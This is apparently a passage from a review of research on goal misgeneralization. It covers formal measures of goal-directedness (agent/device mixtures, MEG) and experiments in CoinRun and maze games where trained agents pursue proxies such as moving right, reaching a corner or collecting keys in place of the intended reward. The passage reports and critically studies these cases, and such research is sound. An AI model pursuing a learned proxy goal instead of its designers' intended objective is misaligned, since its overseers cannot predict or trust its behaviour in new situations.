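Langosco and colleagues use the two mixtures to define goal misgeneralization, competent behaviour out-of-distribution that serves something other than the intended objective. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in a new environment while the agent mixture p_agt exceeds the device mixture p_dev on average over its trajectories there. If reward is low but p_dev is higher, the policy's skills did not carry over, which is a capability failure. The calculation also estimates the behavioural objective, the one the policy appears to pursue.

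They checked the definition in a gridworld and obtained these scores:

| Behaviour | Agent | Device | Posterior for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the capability failure, the agent mixture gives the behaviour a probability of e⁻⁷² and the device mixture e⁻⁶⁹. The ratio is e⁻³, or 0.0498, so with equal priors the posterior probability of an agent is 0.0498 / 1.0498 = 0.047. The published 0.0674 corresponds to a gap of 2.63 between the log-probabilities instead of 3, which the rounding of 72 and 69 can explain. For goal misgeneralization the gap is 15.9, and the odds in favour of an agent are about 8 million to 1.

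Scores grow with the length of a trajectory, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. The device mixture's score of 69 is about what guessing would give, since 50 moves with a probability of 1/4 each score 69.3. It beat the agent mixture in that row without capturing any rules in the behaviour, because the agent mixture did worse than guessing.

The appendix shows that no trained network took part. A script fixed two squares, a start s and a goal g, in a grid of 20 by 20. Every trajectory then began at a new random square:

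- In distribution, the script took the shortest path from the random square to g, where the official goal was.
- For goal misgeneralization, it again took the shortest path to g, although the official goal was now at another random square.
- For capability failure, it moved at random for 50 steps, but if it crossed the shortest path from s to g, it followed that path to g.
- For the robust policy, it took the shortest path to the official goal, which was at a random square.

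The same rule produced both the in-distribution and the misgeneralizing trajectories, so the difference between 5.7 and 14.1 does not measure how purposeful they are. The experiment confirms that the method sorts behaviour correctly when the answer is known. Langosco and colleagues computed the mixtures only for this gridworld. They acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

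### A memorised route

The capability failure imitates a policy that has memorised one route from s to g. If every in-distribution trajectory had started at s, as the paper's main text describes, this policy could have produced exactly the same path as one that navigates. The method would then have given both policies a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, because the two mixtures depend only on the trajectory. The script avoided this by starting in-distribution trajectories at random squares too, where a memorised route is of little use. The first row of the table therefore describes a policy that can find g from anywhere, which a fixed start could not have established.

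The device mixture doesn't guard against mistaking a memorised route for a goal, because its devices respond only to their last move and the kind of cell ahead, and a memorised route needs a rule for each square. Suppose we add devices with such rules and consider a hypothetical 12-step route that is the only shortest way to g. There are 4¹², or about 17 million, ways to assign a move to each of the 12 squares, but at most 400 candidate goals. If both accounts use the same model of mistakes, the goal is about 42,000 times more probable than the memorised route. Further recordings of the same route multiply both probabilities equally, so this ratio stays the same even if the system really did memorise the route. The preference comes entirely from the priors, which favour a goal because it is shorter to state.

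### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the device account and ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, starts from a utility function U. For every average utility that is possible in the environment, they find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a series of models of an agent that pursues U, from hopeless to perfect. They pick the model that best predicts the actual policy π and compare it with uniform guessing:

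$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here π′ ranges over the models and D over the system's decisions. Pa_D is what the system observes when it makes decision D, and |D| is the number of options it has at D. The expectation averages over the situations that π itself leads to.

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting model also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, with an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69, so MEG, the difference between the two, is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between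 two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely a result is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such policies' scores a negative sign. They also prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, whereas it does change the result in the exponential model. When they put the utilities from the cheese example directly into that model, the average log-probability was −0.13, and doubling the utilities changed it to −0.018.

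MEG does not score the heuristic account. A mouse with the single rule "walk toward the smell" gets 0.69, the same as a mouse that plans. In the training mazes of Langosco and colleagues, the cheese policy, the corner policy and the up-right policy take the same paths, so they get the same score as each other.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if a system's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the target. This makes it hard even to tell which goal a score is about. In those training mazes, the mouse gets the cheese exactly when it reaches the top-right corner, so it scores at least as high for reaching the corner as for getting the cheese, whatever it learned.

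MacDermott and colleagues also computed MEG in a small grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent toward it. With the environment's reward as the utility function, the optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8. When they extended the goal to four squares, the optimal policy scored 18.9, because more policies do well at an easier task and success is therefore weaker evidence of a goal. They then used a neural network to find the utility function that best explained the policy, which raised the score to 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it valued only those.

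### No cheese, a black hole and the exact goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They take the cheese out of the grid, so that every route is equally good at obtaining it and a random walk is indistinguishable from a search. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

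MacDermott and colleagues had already covered this case with a theorem. If a system's decisions cannot affect a utility function, its MEG for that function is zero. All policies achieve the same average utility, so the only model left is the most random one, uniform guessing, which is also the baseline that MEG compares models against. Rajcic and Søgaard concede in a footnote that the score is zero, but they object that zero is also the highest possible score in such a grid, so all behaviours tie. That seems harmless, because behaviour in a grid without cheese contains no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese. The same theorem covers their example of a stone that cannot move, as they acknowledge.

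In their next example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They think whether the theorem applies here depends on how one draws the causal diagram. As stated, the theorem requires that no causal path lead from the decision to the utility. But its proof only requires all policies to have the same average utility, which they do here, so the score is again zero. If the user counts falling in from the left and falling in from the right as different outcomes and lets the method choose a utility function for them, a mouse that always goes left can get a positive score and so appear to have a goal.

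Their objection about how specifically to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and it may want the cheese now or for later. It is generally hard to tell a goal with certain conditions from one with the same conditions plus one more. They add that an agent need not represent its whole goal, since a mouse could learn to find cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow.

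This affects the scores in the grid with the cliff, where the narrower goal scored nearly twice as high even though the designers rewarded all four goal squares equally. The existing record contains no case in which the nearest squares were blocked, so one would have to block them to learn whether the policy would accept the others.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that can influence each other, so that each one's best move depends on what the other will do. Causal diagrams for a single agent cannot represent this, and the computation needed for the game-theoretic alternatives grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They also warn against confusing the absence of a goal with the inability to reach it. Measures that account for ability try to prevent this mistake.

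They conclude that a measurement describes the fit between a system and the model someone chose for it. The inventors of both methods largely agree. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and add that a lack of evidence does not imply a lack of goal-directedness. Scores can still be useful despite this objection, but a score means little unless its user also reports the modelling choices behind it.

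### The choices that tilt a score

The prior probability of the two accounts is the easiest choice to examine because it multiplies the odds directly. The published posterior for the capability failure in the gridworld gives odds of about 14 to 1 against an agent, so someone who began at 20 to 1 in favour of an agent would still slightly favour that account. The goal misgeneralization result would hold under any prior against it less extreme than 8 million to 1.

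The number of candidate goals matters because the prior is divided among them. In the grid of Orseau and colleagues, the object that went straight to a balloon favoured the agent account by 6.85. If the list had contained 400 equally weighted goals instead of four, and none of the new ones had helped to explain the path, the lead would have shrunk by ln 100, or 4.6, and the probability of an agent would have fallen from 99.9% to 90%.

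A list of candidate goals can also lack the right kind of goal. One object in their grid headed for the magenta balloon, then turned around and went to the green one. With a single goal per trajectory, the agent mixture scored 92.1, worse than the device mixture's 64.5 (lower is better). When they allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent mixture scored 30.3. Allowing too many goals is the opposite error and brings back Shah's problem. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG if its own actions count as the target. For this reason, they consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes.

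The score also depends heavily on how mistakes are modelled. In the grid with the cliff, MacDermott and colleagues tested policies that were optimal except for a fixed error rate. At a rate of 0.1, MEG was only 2.4 against the environment's reward but 26.1 against a fitted utility function. A likely reason is that their model makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, while these policies err as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' model treats mistakes as equally likely however serious they are, and would easily have identified such a policy.

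The result depends on the baseline against which the goal is scored. Against uniform guessing, any competent set of rules will look goal-directed. Devices that see only the cell ahead are a stronger baseline, but they still cannot express a rule such as "step toward the yellow patch if the way is open". Orseau and colleagues consider a class of devices that contains every computable mapping and gives shorter programs more weight. This class includes a program that takes a goal, works out the best actions and carries them out, so it can imitate any agent with only a fixed penalty for that program's length. The agent account can then never outscore the device account by more than this penalty, however long the recording. If programs are also penalized for computing time but agents are not penalized for planning, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest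 giving goals a lower prior.

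## Separating the coin from the end of the level in CoinRun

The agent-and-device score and MEG both start from a recording of behaviour and compare descriptions of it. An experimenter who can change the environment has another option, the decorrelation test. It places features that always occurred together in training apart, so that the system's behaviour reveals which of them it follows. The best-known example uses the video game CoinRun. Done carefully, such a test has five steps:

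1. List the features that coincided with reward in training.
2. Place them apart, and change as little else as possible.
3. Check that the system's skills survive the change.
4. Compare the result with a baseline that has the same skills but cannot respond to the intended target.
5. Write down the descriptions that still fit, and test them against each other.

Without the check on skills, an experimenter may mistake a confused agent for one with the wrong goal. Accidental collisions with the target may also look like pursuit if there is no baseline.

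### What coincided with the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well trained agents perform on levels they have not seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited, and agents trained on enough of them played almost perfectly on every level.

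That success could not show what the agents had learned to pursue. Each new level had new platforms and monsters, but its coin was still at the far right. Any agent that earned the reward had touched the coin, but it had also moved right most of the way and reached the end of the level and the wall there. The game's designers had laid out the levels this way without intending a trap.

Langosco and colleagues kept this layout for training but used a later version of the game, in which the coin is worth 10. Training on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Their network has no memory and receives one image at a time, so each action depends only on the current image.

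### Moving the coin

The team then put the coin at a random reachable place in each test level. The agent generally ran past or jumped over the coin and continued to the end of the level, where there was no longer anything to collect. The team reported this in a June 2021 post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), and in a conference paper the following year.

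The agent had evidently kept its skills, since it could not have reached the end without getting past the obstacles. Langosco and colleagues also produced a capability failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives.

Shah and colleagues also require that a system be capable of the intended task in the new setting before they say it has misgeneralized its goal. They provisionally count a system as capable if it can do the task well after a little extra training. Running to the end of a level does not show that the agent is capable of collecting the coin. For example, the coin may lie behind the agent, and training on levels that run from left to right gives little practice in turning back.

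Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), at the company Aligned AI, trained an agent on CoinRun in the usual way, then let it explore 50 levels with moved coins and no reward. Their algorithm proposed two reward functions that fitted the original training, one for getting the coin and one for getting to the right. A person chose the coin reward, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of that reward. It then collected 71.70% of randomly placed coins, against 59.13% for the standard agent, and it turned back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind. The extra training was a two-thousandth of the original 200 million steps, which suggests that the standard agent already had most of the skills it needed. The algorithm is proprietary, so other groups cannot easily check the result.

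### A baseline that cannot see the coin

An agent that heads for the end of a level will sometimes run into a coin along the way, so the share of coins collected is weak evidence by itself that the agent is seeking them. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin, and used that to estimate how often an agent that ignores coins completely would miss one and reach the end.

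Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed the coin and reached the end somewhat less often than this baseline, which assumes the coin makes no difference to them. The coin may attract them slightly. They may also have died or got stuck more often than the baseline assumes, which would lower the count because it includes only agents that reach the end.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and ten separately trained agents. They compared the agents' rewards in levels where the coin was visible with their rewards in levels where it was present but invisible. Over 1,000 episodes, the rewards were nearly identical. This comparison is cleaner because the same agents, with the same skills, play both kinds of level. If seeing the coin doesn't raise the reward, the agent must be getting its coins by accident.

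Armstrong and colleagues compared their standard agent with a scripted player that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. On 50,000 test levels, the script collected 55.50% of the coins and the trained agent 59.13%. Over that many levels, a gap of 3.63 points is not plausibly due to chance. But the script has no rule for avoiding monsters or lava, and a player that dies early reaches fewer coins, so the agent could have collected more coins because it survived longer, not because it sought them.

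In an invented example, the script and the trained agent both ignore the coin, and each hits it in 70% of the levels where it gets as far as the coin's position. The script gets that far in 80% of levels and so collects 56% of the coins. The agent gets that far in 85% and collects 59.5%. The 3.5-point difference comes entirely from the agent surviving more often. Armstrong and colleagues consider this explanation plausible. When they watched the agent play, they saw it jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely in one level, with the coin in plain view behind it.

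Their percentages do not match the rates that Langosco and colleagues published because the two groups used different baselines, and the share of coins collected can only be interpreted relative to a baseline.

### Through the wall

The coin doesn't explain the agent's behavior, but several other explanations remain. An agent that runs to the end of every level might be heading for the wall, which stands out in the image and was always beside the coin in training, or it might just be moving right. Langosco and colleagues separated these two explanations by building levels with an end wall that the agent can pass through.

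| Description of the agent | Coin in mid-level | End wall lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Heads for the end wall | Runs on to the wall | Stops at the wall or returns to it |
| Tries to get as far right as possible | Runs on to the wall | Runs through |
| Moves right by reflex | Runs on to the wall | Runs through |
| What the trained agent did | Usually ran on to the wall | Ran through every time |

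The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and passed through it every time. That is enough trials to rule out more than an occasional stop. If the agent had even a 2.6% chance of stopping each time, it would have passed through all 114 times only about one time in twenty.

The same experiment exposed a split inside the trained system. Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which one network has two outputs. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the reward still to come. Training uses this estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the actor plays without the critic.

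To find out what the critic responds to, the team averaged its estimates over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. High estimates at the end made sense in training, because an agent that had reached the end had passed all the obstacles and was about to be rewarded.

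With a permeable wall, the critic's value estimates no longer matched the actor's behavior. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept moving right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor to move right, and they call the actor's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Training did not correct this mismatch because the coin lay next to the wall and ended the level before the agent could go further.

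An observer who relied on the critic would have wrongly predicted in all 114 cases that the agent would stop at the wall. This matters to anyone who hopes to infer a system's goal from one of its components, because the critic seems the natural one to examine, since it assigns a value to every situation.

Other methods of examining the network gave less definite results. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the critic highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, and the team inferred only that the wall seems more important. In the 2021 post, jbkjr and Langosco applied tools from an earlier interpretability study. In that study, the network had appeared to attach value to the coin in ordinary levels. When the coins were moved, the network generally did not value them, and the feature that had picked out coins no longer appeared as a distinct feature. They called these results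 "somewhat inconclusive".

Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the earlier study, commented under the post that this comparison had changed more than the coin. The network had learned from the original CoinRun, but the test levels came from the later version, which lacks some grey squares at the top left of the screen. The team had also used the changed levels to choose which features to examine, so the network may have had a coin feature that they didn't select. His criticism doesn't affect the counts of missed coins or the permeable wall, and he had no doubt that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

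### How little variety it takes

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels, most with the coin at the end and some with it in a random place. Randomizing 2% of the levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, and randomizing more reduced it further. A reader of the 2021 post, adamShimi, estimated from its graph that 2% cut the failures to about a third. He also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as randomization increased, and wondered whether they had learned that going right was not enough but were not yet competent at anything more complicated.

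Training shifted the agents toward the coin, which is surprising because they had little reward to gain from it. The standard agent of Armstrong and colleagues missed about 41% of randomly placed coins. If 2% of levels have such coins, an agent that ignores them misses about 0.8% of all coins.

Shah and colleagues varied the position of the coin instead of the share of levels in which it was moved. They placed it at one of three positions in the rightmost 20% of the level, spaced a tenth of the level's length apart. Agents trained this way collected coins placed anywhere in a level, including the large part where they had never seen one. The coin therefore did not have to appear everywhere in training, as long as "go to the end" was no longer a reliable way to get it.

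Such small corrections are not reliable in general. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies the problem in theory and in generated gridworlds. Training that approximately maximises average reward can still produce goal misgeneralization, because situations that expose the wrong goal may be too rare to affect the average much. Training that minimises worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best achievable reward, does not have this weakness. In the experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on varied levels, although they did not always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

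The 2% result means that two systems with nearly the same training may follow different features. A summary such as "the coin was almost always at the end" is therefore not enough for someone testing a finished system to predict which feature it follows. The tester has to know whether there were any exceptions, or run the test.

### An agent that asks for help

Later, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that an agent in the same game registers the misplaced coin as unusual. They trained one agent with the coin at the end and another, the expert, with the coin at random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins, handing a decision to the expert whenever the uncertainty in its action probabilities exceeded a chosen threshold.

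Asking for help raised the score, but the requests came late. The agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, and asked most often after reaching the far right wall. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may have realised there that the coin was missing. A simpler possibility is that levels ended at the wall in training, so standing there while the game continues is unfamiliar whether or not the agent registers coins. Asking at random moments did better than asking when uncertain, presumably because it brought in the expert before the agent passed the coin.

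The group then trained two helper policies to decide when to call the expert. One received the screen image and called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal features from near the end of its network. It called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin at all.

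If that is right, the network no longer represents the coin by the time it chooses an action, so the agent isn't seeing the coin and deciding against it. The evidence is indirect. Coins in the helper's training levels often lay on ledges, and the helper that worked from internal features beat even the expert playing alone. Because ledges were such a useful cue, the helper had little to gain from any faint information about coins that the features may have contained. The post by jbkjr and Langosco also reported some sensitivity to the coin, though in a different network. The result applies only to agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level, since agents that saw a few moved coins clearly do register them.

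All these experiments used small networks that learned one game from scratch. Recent work on which features an agent learns to pursue, such as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), has used mazes with pairs of objects instead.

### A goal or a reflex

The tests rule out the description "this agent pursues the coin" for agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level. Three groups, using two training algorithms between them, observed the same behaviour, and seeing the coin made little or no difference to how much the agents collected. This conclusion rests on comparisons with agents that cannot see or respond to the coin, rather than on the videos. Shah and colleagues call their own clips cherry-picked.

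It is much less clear what goal to attribute to the agent instead of getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues favour "move right", which in 2021 they called an action-space proxy, meaning a simple pattern in what the agent does. Shah and colleagues instead describe a goal of reaching a place, the end of the level. A network that plans how to move right would run past the coin and through the permeable wall, but so would one that follows rules such as "run right, and jump if there is a gap or a monster ahead".

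Langosco and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that other objectives may explain the behaviour, that they only need to show that a plausible proxy exists, and that their work does not show that the network runs its own search. They did not compute the agent and device scores for CoinRun, so their use of the word "goal" there is based on how the behaviour looks.

Two scenes that Armstrong and colleagues describe are just as ambiguous. In one, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall. It may be running a reflex that nothing switches off, or it may have reached the outcome it represents, after which no action is better than another. In a different level, the standard agent stays stuck on the left near some monsters, while the retrained agent jumps straight to the coin. The standard agent may have a rule for avoiding monsters that blocks its rule for moving right, or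 it may have a destination but be unable to find a safe way past the monsters.

In CoinRun, it is hard to tell whether an agent is trying to reach the right-hand end of the level or just moving right, because moving right nearly always leads to the end. A test would need levels like the mazes with unfamiliar detours, such as ones where the only route to the end first goes a long way back to the left. As in the mazes, an agent that got stuck might still be trying to reach the end but plan poorly.

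## Separating the cheese from the corner in mazes

In a maze, unlike in CoinRun, no single direction leads to the goal, so a mouse that reaches the top-right corner cannot be relying on a fixed direction.

The maze network of Langosco and colleagues also has no memory, so simple rules fail quickly. At each step, it picks a move based on a single image of the whole maze. Suppose its rule is to go up or right when it can and to step back from a dead end. After it steps back, the image is practically the same as the one that led it in, so it goes in again. Unless a random move frees it, it repeats this until time runs out. To avoid getting stuck, it has to turn away where the passage branches off, perhaps ten squares earlier, which requires information about the whole passage.

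### Heuristics that can solve a maze

Rules can provide this information without planning. A well-known procedure for mazes without loops treats every open square with walls on three sides as a wall, and repeats this until nothing changes. If it leaves the mouse's square and the top-right corner open, only the route between them remains. Each round uses only information about each square and its neighbours, and the procedure never estimates what a move leads to. A tester could check whether a network solves mazes with short dead ends but goes wrong at long ones, as it would if it could carry out only a few rounds.

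A looser set of rules might also be enough to lead the mouse to the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a study of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained, proposes that many components inside it respond to different inputs and each raise the score of one direction. The last layers add up these contributions, and the mouse moves in the direction with the largest total. Such a network could have learned local routes toward the corner from thousands of mazes without representing the corner as an outcome.

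Learned routes of this kind carry over easily because the test mazes come from the same generator as the training mazes. According to the study, if rows and columns are numbered from zero, squares with two even coordinates are always open and squares with two odd coordinates are always walls. New mazes therefore share part of their layout with the training mazes. A harder test would use mazes with loops, where two routes of different lengths lead to the same place. A system that plans well should take the shorter route, even if the longer one looks more like the routes it learned.

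### Cheese in one square, then in a region

In the basic experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When the cheese was then placed randomly, the mouse ignored it and went to the top-right corner. The random placement makes it possible to distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the top-right corner".

Langosco and colleagues then weakened the link between cheese and corner by training more networks with the cheese placed randomly within a square region at the top right, with sides ranging from 1 to 16. Networks trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the networks still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

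Going to the corner is no longer a good way to earn reward. In a region of 5 by 5 squares, at least nine are always open, so the cheese lies in the corner square itself at most one time in nine. A mouse that went there without looking would sometimes run into the cheese on the way, but would often miss it. A commenter on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a post about the network trained with this region, made the same point and concluded that the network must have learned to respond to the cheese, at least near the corner, rather than learning one wrong goal that happened to fit the training.

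A policy of heading for the top right, then going to the cheese once it is close, would explain the result. This policy earns full reward in training. The equivalent policy in CoinRun would too, yet Shah and colleagues' agents learned to collect coins anywhere after training with only three coin positions near the end of the level. The experiments differ in the game, the training algorithm and the network's memory, and it is unclear which of these matters. The amount of variety that prevents an agent from learning a proxy in one game may therefore not be enough in another.

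*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* offers what it calls a wild guess about the training history. The mouse may have learned early on to go to the corner, then begun to shift toward the cheese, and reached full reward before the shift was complete. In the paper's test on 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the network trained on the 5 by 5 region found the cheese in about 40% of them.

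### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

The corner experiments tested whether the mouse pursued an object or a location. To compare colour with shape, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random position, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The mouse could not rely on position, so it had to follow either colour or shape. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

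*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a flaw in this comparison. The network receives images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. If the two objects vanish independently, a mouse that picks at random between the objects it can see, or between both if it sees neither, would reach the gem in about 65% of trials. Visibility alone therefore probably doesn't explain the 89%, but the preference for colour is weaker than that figure suggests.

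They built a simpler version without this flaw. The mazes were 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, so the mouse could always reach either object without crossing the other. The objects had pure colours. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. But trained agents needed only four steps on average to reach an object, so these mazes test only which feature a system follows, not whether it can find its way around long detours.

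An agent walking to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object along the way in about 20% of trials, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

In their first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line, and others still chose the gem. A tester who had tried only the red line would have concluded that these agents follow colour.

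The explanation lies in how an image reaches the network. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. Against a black background, the objects look like this in the two channels that matter:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
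| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent that detects its target through the green channel alone cannot tell a green line from the yellow line it was trained on, and it cannot see a red line. It picks the green line over the yellow gem, as if it cared about shape, but picks the gem over the red line, as if it cared about colour. An agent that uses only the red channel makes the opposite choices. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the patterned backgrounds in their first experiment made the green channel more useful, since the results for red and green lines were much more similar on black backgrounds.

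The colour channels only partly explain the agents' preferences. If they explained them fully, agents that preferred a green line to a red one should also have preferred the gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, a relationship Ramanauskas and Şimşek call less robust than they expected. Still, the result is a reason to take care when listing candidate features for a decorrelation test. People naturally think in terms of colour and shape, but the network's input has a green channel, which was not on the original list.

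### One recipe, many networks

Next, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents, again differing only in their seed, to reach a white line on a black background. A white line can be detected in more ways because it shows up in all three colour channels. The researchers tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair. Several agents behaved in ways that no other agent did. One was the only agent to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another was strongly drawn to purple lines, and did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in a single channel's colour.

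The frequency of about 1 in 500 is a rough estimate, since it rests on single cases that the researchers found by searching the data for oddities. At that rate, a tester could easily miss such a network. Someone who trained and examined 100 networks would have about an 82% chance of never seeing one.

A finding about what a network follows therefore applies to that network, not to its training recipe. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that such a finding may hold for one checkpoint, a saved version of a network, and fail after retraining with another seed. A recipe can still make some results much more likely than others. Langosco and colleagues found the same proxies across several seeds in each of their experiments, and most of the first 100 agents in the follow-up agreed with each other. Researchers can estimate how often a recipe produces each kind of network by testing many of them, but they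 have to test the particular network in use to learn which kind it is. Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that their environment may have been too simple for agents to learn meaningful generalisations, and that they expect more complex agents to show real preferences between colour and shape.

### Keys and chests

In the experiments so far, the proxy coincided with the target or lay near it. In the keys-and-chests game, the proxy is a means to the target. The mouse collects keys in a maze and uses up one key to open each chest, which earns it a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could earn a reward and collecting all of them was a sound strategy. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

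The trained mouse went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed the reward and gained nothing. The experiment distinguishes learning to open chests from learning to collect keys and sometimes visit chests, and the mouse's behaviour fits the second. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to collect keys because keys come more often than rewards and predict them well.

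Two other descriptions remain possible. The mouse may have a habit of approaching any key it sees, or it may pursue opened chests and have learned in training to believe that keys are always scarce. That belief would be wrong in the test mazes, much as the medical AI's beliefs could be wrong about patients on a second drug.

The game shows collected keys in the top-right corner of the screen, and the mouse occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures while chests remained unopened. This favours a habit of moving toward keys over a goal of owning them, since the mouse already had those keys. But a planner that mistook the pictures for keys in the maze would do the same, and Langosco and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

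### The square where the paths part

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the network trained with the cheese in the 5 by 5 region in more detail. In some mazes it goes to the cheese, in others to the top-right corner, and in a few to neither. They asked whether features of the maze predict which it will be. (They also located and changed activations that track the cheese, which is evidence from inside the network.)

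The decision square is where the direct route to the cheese splits from the direct route to the corner. Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 mazes and excluded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in the region used for training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and tested it on mazes left out of the fitting. Three features proved stable:

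- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

Each distance had a negative weight, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the distance was greater. Together, the distances predicted the result correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". This is a little over a third fewer errors. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable because the network chooses its moves partly at random.

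| Features used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| None (always "cheese") | 71.4% |

The distance between the cheese and the corner matters most. In one maze from the earlier post, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it refuses a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

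The straight-line distance to the cheese attracted the most interest because a mouse has to walk around walls, so this distance should not matter once the number of steps is known. Turner, who supervised the project, had proposed testing for an effect of straight-line distance before the work began. In the main analysis, the effect persisted after Mini and colleagues controlled for walking distance.

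It is also the least secure of the three results. The two distances to the cheese are so strongly correlated that a regression has trouble separating their effects, and dropping the straight-line distance lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The paper reports that its conclusions held in a second set of 10,000 mazes, but the team wrote in a comment under the earlier post that the straight-line distance was not predictive in certain regressions on that set. The paper's table for a regression on six features also gives this distance a positive weight, although the text says that its sign never flipped.

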